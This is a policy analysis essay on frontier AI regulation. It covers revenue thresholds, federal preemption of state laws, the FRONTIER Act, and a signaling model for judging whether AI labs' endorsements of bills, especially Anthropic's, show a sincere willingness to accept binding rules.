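Exempting small companies removes most of the burden that fixed costs place on them, but a company that outgrows the exemption takes on the whole cost at once.

Suppose a law's duties cost $8 million a year and apply above $500 million in revenue, and that a developer keeps half of any extra revenue as profit. (All figures except the threshold are invented.) A developer with $495 million in revenue pays nothing. If it signs a $10 million contract, it earns another $5 million in profit but must spend $8 million on compliance, leaving it $3 million worse off. It would need about $516 million in revenue to be as well off as it was at $500 million.

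French labor law shows that companies respond to size thresholds. Many of its requirements begin when a company has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found well over twice as many firms with 49 employees as with 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labor, and that the total loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Some firms may have misreported their size rather than limited it, and the GDP figures depend on the economists' model, but the excess of firms just below 50 employees is hard to explain without the law.

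Frontier developers would probably react less because they grow so fast. A company that doubles its revenue every year would go from $500 million to $516 million in about 17 days, so it would be foolish to stop growing to avoid the threshold. The threshold matters more when the rule is expensive. If a license and its delays cost $100 million a year, the company would have to reach $700 million to make up the loss, which would take about six months at the same pace. If a company held back for that reason, the leading labs would benefit.

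Drafters can make the increase in duties at a size threshold less abrupt. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill from July, has three tiers of duties and gives a company 90 days to publish its framework after it first qualifies as large. It also adds up revenue and spending over 36 months, so a company would gain little by moving one contract from December to January. Under the state laws, which use the previous calendar year, moving a contract could keep a company below the threshold.

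A small flaw in the bill is that it counts security and evaluation as development spending, so a company approaching the $1 billion threshold could stay below it by cutting safety testing.

### Why a lab might accept a costly federal law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It can make a federal rule attractive to a lab even when complying with the rule is expensive.

Suppose a federal bill would cost a leading lab $60 million a year and override state AI laws. The state laws already in force cost the lab $10 million. The lab also sees a 50% chance that a large state will soon pass a rule costing $200 million, so without the bill it expects to pay $110 million. The bill's effect on the lab depends on what one compares it with:

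| Illustrative comparison | Change in the lab's yearly cost |
|---|---|
| No regulation at all | Up $60 million |
| State laws in force | Up $50 million |
| State laws in force and those likely to pass | Down $50 million |

The lab could truthfully tell Congress that it was asking for stricter rules than it faces today, and still expect to save $50 million.

This gain doesn't come from rivals, so it isn't a shielding effect. Preemption mainly makes the law bind the lab less.

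In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The pause would have preempted state laws while offering almost nothing in return. After the vote, supporters of preemption needed to offer something in exchange.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed such a trade on June 4, 2026, when they released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which later became the FRONTIER Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would have created federal duties on disclosure, incident reporting and outside verification. It would also have blocked, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

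Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks that as written it would do more harm than good. He likes that the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. California can't do that, and he says xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones document.

He objected to the breadth of the preemption. Courts tend to look at what a state law does rather than how it is worded. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, a state rule for chatbots might count as regulating development if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override California's law on disclosing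 training data and a Texas law against developing AI to make child sexual abuse material, neither of which has much to do with catastrophic risk.

He worried more about laws that don't exist yet. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and he expects them to pass stronger ones as the risks become harder to deny. The draft would have blocked many of those laws from 2027 to 2029. He would have accepted federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports that replaced only the state rules on the same subjects.

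Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption.

### The July FRONTIER Act

The sponsors came much closer to a one-to-one trade in July with the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers in only three areas of catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still have protected children and regulated how companies use AI. King quotes Bullock as calling the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

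States would have lost most of their power over disclosure and testing. They would probably have lost licensing too, because the clause on audits also covers any requirement that a developer get approval before release. But liability isn't among the three preempted areas, so a state could apparently still have made labs strictly liable for catastrophes, and preemption would have done little for a lab more worried about lawsuits than compliance.

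The wording left some doubt about whether the bill would override state laws already in force. A ban on "new substantive obligations" might spare them, and King describes the bill as overriding new state laws. But Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill's preemption would start immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill would also have given labs a year to publish their frameworks, so if it did override the state laws, labs might not have been legally required to publish one during that year.

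The preemption also had no end date. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay, notes that it didn't depend on the federal duties staying in force. If a court had struck down the bill's transparency rules, states still couldn't have enforced their own. The essay says this was probably an oversight, since one sentence would fix it, but the consequences could have been serious.

### The case for one national standard

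The usual argument for preemption is that fifty sets of rules are wasteful and sometimes contradictory. Several sponsors make this argument in a press release from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). King adds that contradictory laws could force a company to build separate products for different states or to leave some states.

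Small developers have the most to lose from differing state laws. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with each state's AI law costs $200,000 in legal fees. Complying in 20 states would then cost $4 million, which is a fifth of revenue for a start-up that earns $20 million but a tiny share of a leading lab's.

This argument is good when applied to laws on chatbots, hiring or training data, which can cover companies of any size, but weak when applied to the frontier safety laws, because those exempt most small developers from nearly all their requirements. The three states' frontier laws also use the same thresholds and impose similar duties, and CSIS finds that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share their priorities. For now, the leading labs would save the most from replacing the frontier laws.

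The broad preemption in the June draft would therefore have helped start-ups most, but it would also have removed the most protection from the public. The narrow preemption in the July bill would have removed less protection but done little for start-ups.

Federal capacity is a better argument for a federal standard than the burden on small companies. Bullock points out that the federal government has far more expertise than any state and that only it can realistically handle national security. He doubts that Illinois can run a demanding audit program for companies based elsewhere. These are reasons to pass a federal law, but such a law doesn't have to stop states from doing more.

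Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4, 2026 that none of the leading federal proposals (the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act) would preempt stronger state laws, and called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Under any of these bills, a lab would have to follow both the federal rules and any stricter state laws. Preemption may return, since the bill that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September would have overridden state AI laws.

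### Comparing a bill with the law that would otherwise apply

A fair way to judge any such bundle is to list what a lab would have to do if the bill passed and what it would have to do if the bill failed. The second list should include the state laws in force, the state laws likely to pass, and any better federal bill that this one would displace. Comparing the lists duty by duty helps because a bill can be stricter on one point and weaker on another.

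For the June draft, the comparison looks like this:

| Duty | If the draft failed | If the draft passed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Illinois audits yearly from 2028, mainly for compliance | Verifiers report every six months, starting within a year, and also judge whether safeguards are adequate |
| Safety framework | No minimum quality | Commerce can set a minimum |
| Reporting an incident | 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
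| Whistleblowers | California and Illinois protect safety staff who report serious dangers | Federal protection only for reporting violations of federal law |
| State laws of 2027 to 2029 | States can add stronger duties | No new state laws on model development for three years |

The draft would probably have bound the leading labs more tightly than the state laws already passed, because its outside checks were much stronger. According to Bullock, however, it was unclear whether a lab would have to fix the problems a verifier found, which made this advantage less certain.

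The last row is decisive, and it depends on a forecast of what states would do. New York and Illinois each went further than California within ten months, which supports Bullock's expectation that states would keep adding duties. But states have also rejected the most demanding proposals, such as SB 1047. Someone who expected the states to stop at audits could reasonably have supported the draft.

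Its opponents were also betting that Congress would offer something better. The December bills are better on preemption, and two of them are much stricter, but none has passed. If none does, the labs will have avoided the draft's federal verifiers, and the public will have only the protections that states manage to enact.

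## Which endorsements would show that a lab means to bind itself?

Comparing a bill with the law that would otherwise apply shows roughly how much the bill would burden a lab, but not why the lab supports it. An endorsement is good evidence of sincerity only if a lab that cared only about profit wouldn't have made it.

### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence worked out this idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't directly observe an applicant's ability, so they may use a degree as evidence of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a degree adds $40,000 to a graduate's earnings, and getting it costs an able student $20,000 in money and effort and a weaker student $60,000. Only the able student will get one, so the degree is reliable evidence of ability even if the courses teach nothing useful. If it cost the weaker student $30,000, both would get it and employers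 couldn't use it to tell them apart.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon applied similar reasoning to governments that threaten war. A government can sink costs, for example by paying to move troops to a border, or it can tie its hands by making a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning. The money spent on moving troops is gone whatever happens next, while the threat harms the government only if it backs down.

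Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, of the Washington research center CSET, applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). They added costs that a company commits to keep paying, and costs that it pays at once but may later recover. One of their examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similar product, which gave up a possible commercial lead. The paper compared Anthropic favorably with OpenAI, although Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.

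Endorsing a bill has almost no immediate downside for a lab. The downside comes later, if the bill passes or if the lab changes its mind and people notice.

### When a commercial lab would endorse anyway

Suppose a lab must choose between endorsing a bill and staying silent. Four quantities matter:

- *R* is the reputational gain from endorsing, such as easier hiring, which the lab gets whether or not the bill passes.
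- *D* is how much the endorsement raises the bill's chance of becoming law.
- *C* is what the law would cost the lab, compared with the law that would otherwise apply.
- *G* is what the lab would gain because the law burdens its rivals.

*C* and *G* put binding strength and shielding effect into money. A purely commercial lab endorses the bill if:

*R + D × (G − C) > 0*

So it stays silent only if its net cost, *C − G*, is more than *R ÷ D*. If *R* is $20 million (all the figures in this example are invented), the result depends heavily on *D*:

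| How much the endorsement raises the chance of passage | Net cost above which a commercial lab stays silent |
|---|---|
| Not at all | None, so it always endorses |
| 2 percentage points | $1 billion |
| 20 percentage points | $100 million |

Suppose a law would cost a lab a net $300 million, and endorsing it would gain the lab $20 million in reputation. If the endorsement raises the law's chance of passing by two percentage points, the expected loss is $6 million, so even a cynical lab would endorse it. If the endorsement raises that chance by 20 points, the expected loss is $60 million, and a cynical lab would stay silent.

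A sincere lab also values the safety that the law would bring. If it values that safety at $500 million, it would endorse the $300 million law in both cases. When its endorsement adds 20 points, it would still refuse a law with a net cost above $600 million, so an endorsement separates the two kinds of lab only if the net cost is between $100 million and $600 million. Both kinds would endorse a law that costs less than that, and neither would endorse one that costs more.

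A lab gives up little by backing a bill that has no chance of passing, because it improves its reputation and will never have to comply. It also gives up little by backing a bill that is certain to pass, since it would have to comply anyway. OpenAI's 2023 call for a licensing agency was close to the first case, because it wasn't attached to any bill.

A lab can also make an endorsement cheaper by planning to withdraw it. If it would do so before the vote in three cases out of four, an endorsement that seems to add 20 points adds only about five, and a commercial lab would back laws with a net cost of up to $400 million. Withdrawing might damage the lab's reputation, but only if people were still paying attention.

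The reputational gain, *R*, can also grow, because a lab has more to gain from faking an endorsement if people find endorsements convincing. Raising *R* from $20 million to $60 million would triple every threshold in the table. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, which is a reason to think that *R* is large for Anthropic. Labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, so $20 million may be much too low.

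An endorsement will rarely settle whether a lab is sincere, because outsiders can only guess how likely sincere and commercial labs are to endorse a bill. Suppose half of all labs are sincere, the other half are commercial, and 80% of the sincere ones would endorse a bill. If 40% of the commercial labs would also endorse it, an endorsement raises the chance that a lab is sincere from 50% to 67%. If only 10% of them would, the chance rises to 89%.

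### Anthropic and the state laws

Anthropic is the best test case because it has taken more positions on AI bills than most labs. On December 7, 2026, Amodei defended its record in a long reply to a critic on X. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, translates the whole reply.

Amodei says Anthropic concluded in 2024 that California's SB 1047 would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. Anthropic was too small to count as one. If he is right, a large lab's position can matter a great deal, and *D* may be well above two points for Anthropic today.

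By his account, he spent weeks on the bill, wrote most of the company's letter proposing amendments, and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. Those companies still found the amended bill too strict. Anthropic then published a cautious letter of support, and Amodei phoned the governor to repeat the company's position. An investor had made extreme threats to get the company to oppose the bill outright. If that account is accurate, Anthropic lost some goodwill among investors by supporting SB 1047, so *R* may have been small or even negative. That would make the support more informative, although the letter's caution makes it less so.

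Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. The endorsement is weak evidence of sincerity, even though the bill had a real chance of passing, because the law mostly required Anthropic to do what it already did. When *C* is close to zero, a commercial lab would endorse a bill just to improve its reputation.

Amodei denies that Anthropic settled for a weak law. In 凤凰网科技's translation, he says that the company wrote a stronger draft earlier, and that the bill's author had to compromise until another large AI company was at least neutral. He also says that SB 53 allowed Anthropic to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. If Anthropic published the stronger draft, it would be better evidence than the endorsement, because outsiders could see which burdens the company had been willing to accept.

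Support for the Massachusetts bill is a better test than support for SB 53. The bill would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, three times as often as the Illinois audits. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with Google and OpenAI over it. Those two companies' opposition suggests that the bill would impose a real burden, which small rivals would avoid. But Anthropic already invites METR to review its risk reports, so it may have less to change than Google or OpenAI would. Part of its support could come from the same motive as Pymetrics' lobbying for hiring audits.

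Anthropic also opposed the ten-year pause on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025. The pause would have saved the company money, and Amodei believes its willingness to fight over such issues is part of why some government departments treated it with hostility. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic means to bind itself, because a lab that cared only about profit could have kept quiet and let others oppose the pause.

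### The June framework

In June 2026, Anthropic said in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer sufficient and that governments should have legal authority to block dangerous deployments.

Anthropic's accompanying Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, but the revenue and spending thresholds would still exempt most start-ups. Covered developers would need an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. Fines would grow with worldwide revenue and with each repeat violation.

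Under two of the framework's provisions, labs would have given up protections that a commercial lab would want. Compliance would not give a lab immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption in its favor. Congress could override state law only by passing a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only on the subjects that regime covered. The framework was weaker than New York on incident reporting, allowing labs 15 days rather than 72 hours.

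Anthropic offered options for blocking a model. An agency could forbid a lab to deploy further models until it corrected a violation, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Or the agency could be required to sue and let a court decide. Legislators could start with a lighter version and strengthen it later.

The strictest version of this plan would bind Anthropic tightly and do little to protect it. But the framework wasn't a bill, so publishing it probably did little to change what Congress would pass. Publishing it also won Anthropic credit for supporting a blocking power without committing the company to a strong one.

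### The October draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. The company's spokesperson said the draft "represents the proposals" in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The draft was weaker than the framework's strongest options on several points:

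| Subject | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government develops standards, considers licensing, and may assign highly rated evaluators at random | Evaluators register and certify themselves, and the lab can pay them |
| Blocking a model | Several options, from direct agency action to a lawsuit | Only a federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Risks that justify blocking | Significant risk of catastrophe, including from automated research that makes other dangers worse | Foreseeable, imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
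| State law | Overridden only by a very strong federal law, and narrowly | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, with states also unable to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
| Liability | No safe harbor | State common law on liability stays in place |

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft bill barred every other agency and official from suspending a model. The imminent risk had to meet the same harm threshold as in SB 53.

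Hashim (2026) made the most detailed criticism in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. He considered the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act, which would have licensed its verifiers. Charlie Bullock predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft also required the court to decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it didn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

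Hashim also objected that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. He did find some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, on companies' security and on models that escape or automate AI research.

A confidential draft is usually better evidence of what a lab wants than a public framework. The lab expects few people to read the draft, so it gains little reputation from it, but a busy congressional office may copy the wording into a bill. In the model, *R* is close to zero and *D* is fairly high, so a commercial lab would circulate the draft only if it expected to gain from it. The lab could easily have expected to gain from this draft, because it would have replaced state laws that were likely to get stricter.

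The draft gives outsiders little reason to think that Anthropic was willing to make sacrifices for stricter rules, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic was insincere. A lab that cared about safety but expected nothing better from a Republican Congress might have written much the same draft.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days, in a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, and promised to revise the wording on state law. He said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He defended the harm thresholds as the same as California's, but agreed that it was probably time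 to reconsider them.

Amodei later admitted that Anthropic shouldn't have presented the text as what looked like a complete bill, and that its preemption was too broad. He said that he hadn't read it because it wasn't a major push to pass a law, and that he had told his team to go ahead with it to show that Anthropic was serious about the framework. Both statements may be true, but a draft that the chief executive didn't read is poor evidence of how serious the company was.

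By the end of November Amodei's position had become stricter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that compliance shouldn't protect companies from liability. The change would have been more informative if it had come before the leak, when Anthropic was under less pressure. But it still constrains the company somewhat, because critics can now compare each bill Anthropic backs in 2027 with a specific public promise.

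### Limits on the government's discretion

Anthropic had good reason to worry about giving officials wide discretion, since the Commerce Department had restricted Fable 5 four months before the leak. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it shouldn't be so high that nobody ever does. Mowshowitz replied that some AI disasters can't be undone, so the government must be able to take a model down before arguing the case. He also took the danger of abuse seriously, but thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

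Amodei also argues, in the reply that 凤凰网科技 translated, that an agency with unlimited discretion may approve models too easily because it doesn't have to follow a careful process. He says an agency that must justify its decisions, for instance to a court, is often stricter in practice. This is plausible, because officials who expect a lawsuit have a reason to collect better evidence. But they might also avoid bringing cases they could lose, and Amodei names no agency that became stricter for this reason.

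The fear of political abuse explains some of the draft's limits much better than others. Court review would help a lab that officials had singled out. The June framework's option of holding all equally capable models to the same standard would help too, without making a dangerous model harder to stop. But letting evaluators certify themselves and telling a court to weigh only the harm of blocking would do little to protect a lab from a vindictive official. Those provisions mostly reduce the law's burden on the lab.

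### Political money

Donations are harder to fake than statements because a company spends the money whether or not a bill passes. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Amodei says the company has funded opposition to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state rules.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of Leading the Future's founding donors, along with Andreessen Horowitz. In late 2025 the group chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. OpenAI praised the act the following July.

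Brockman's donations were personal, so they don't show what OpenAI as a company wanted, but they still matter for judging its endorsements. If a company's support raises a bill's chance of passing by five percentage points and its president's donations lower that chance by five, the company gets credit for endorsing the bill without making it any more likely to pass.

Anthropic's $20 million donation is modest evidence on the other side. The company takes in that much in less than three hours at its current annualized revenue, and the donation may have helped it recruit and keep employees who worry about safety. Donors who help elect friendly legislators may also later ask them for weaker audits or broader preemption, so the donation is stronger evidence of sincerity if the company's private requests are as strict as its public ones.

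### The delay in training the next model

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no particular incident had caused it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

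The delay burdens Anthropic whatever Congress does, so Anthropic can't get the credit while counting on the measure to fail. The delay doesn't burden any rival. Its six weeks are nearly half of the 93-day lead that Fable 5.1 had over the best open-weight model, and Amodei points out that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence that it means to bind itself than its calls for the whole industry to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to an earlier call of this kind on the grounds that Anthropic was winning the race. An industry-wide slowdown would keep Anthropic ahead, but it gives up part of its lead by waiting alone.

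How much the delay cost Anthropic is uncertain. Its shares, which had started trading less than two weeks before, rose 15.9% that day, which would normally suggest that investors didn't expect the delay to hurt profits badly. But Nolan reports that rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Anthropic could have offset some of the cost by using some of the idle chips to serve customers. Outsiders can't tell whether the model was otherwise ready to train in November, though the evaluators now working inside the company might be able to.

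A delay can hurt a company a lot and still do little for safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) said that essay was a step in the right direction but didn't go far enough, and argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called this so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Amodei wants a law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. The short wait is weak evidence about whether Anthropic means to bind itself, because a sincere lab might wait only briefly on its own for fear of being overtaken and ask for a law that makes everybody wait longer, while a commercially motivated lab might do the same to slow its rivals.

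The delay isn't self-binding, though, since Anthropic can start training whenever it likes.

### Ranking possible endorsements

The best signals come from rules that would bind a leading lab tightly without shielding it, and from bills whose fate the lab could change:

| What the lab endorses | Value as a signal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bill close to a vote that lets a regulator block the lab's models, exempts small rivals and leaves state law alone | Strong | High net cost, and the endorsement could decide the outcome |
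| Strict liability for catastrophes, without a cap or compulsory insurance | Strong if the bill could pass | It costs rich labs most and may help small rivals |
| Frequent outside evaluation of large labs, over other labs' objections | Moderate | The cost is real, but a lab that already invites reviews pays less |
| A license that newcomers also need | Weak to moderate | It binds the lab, but the lab may gain from its rivals' delays |
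| A disclosure law that matches the lab's own practice | Weak | Complying costs little |
| A framework or speech with no bill behind it | Very weak | It has little effect on what becomes law |
| A safe harbor, or a federal law that replaces stricter state ones | None | A commercial lab would want it too |

OpenAI's original support for SB 3444 belongs in the last row, and its 2026 blueprint for a federal law belongs in the row above. The blueprint would be only a little more informative if it were a bill, because a lab could still release its model whatever the tests found.

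In his November essay, Amodei says that AI companies should pay for harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. This is a negligence standard, which is weaker than the strict liability in the second row. Strict liability would cost a leading lab more, so supporting it would be stronger evidence that the lab means to bind itself, although Amodei may simply think it is unfair.

Endorsements may become more informative in 2027. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of Congress in January. If a large lab's support could then raise a bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points instead of two, a commercial lab would have to be much more careful about what it praised. Amodei has promised to work personally for strong rules, and to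 support bills or try to amend them depending on how well they fit his November principles. An early endorsement of the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act by name would be much better evidence that Anthropic means to bind itself than another essay, especially if its lobbyists asked for the same things in private.

### When a refusal is not a bad sign

A sincere lab may oppose a badly designed rule, because it has no more reason than a commercial lab to support a rule that would not make AI safer. It may also endorse a weak bill because it thinks nothing stronger can pass, which is how Amodei explains Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53.

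Outsiders can judge a lab's objection to a rule partly by what the lab proposes instead. If it proposes a different rule that would burden it about as much, the objection is probably about design. If every change it proposes would make the rule easier on the lab, outsiders should be more suspicious. In its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic asked California to remove most enforcement that could take place before any harm occurred and to abandon plans for a new regulator. Both changes would have made the bill easier on Anthropic, but they may also have been sensible, since nobody had a reliable list of precautions for officials to enforce.

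Amodei asks critics not to dismiss such objections automatically, because training and releasing models teaches a lab how a rule would work in practice. He has a point, but outsiders can't easily check claims based on private experience, so a lab that wants them to believe an objection should publish as much of the evidence as it can.

Judging a lab's sincerity by how much a rule would cost it can also favor useless rules over useful ones. If a lab endorsed, for the sake of safety, a law that made each leading lab spend $500 million a year on useless paperwork, that would be strong evidence of sincerity, but no lab that understood the law would endorse it for that reason. A rule requiring labs to share warnings about escaped models would cost them little and could prevent a disaster, even though every lab might endorse it for selfish reasons.
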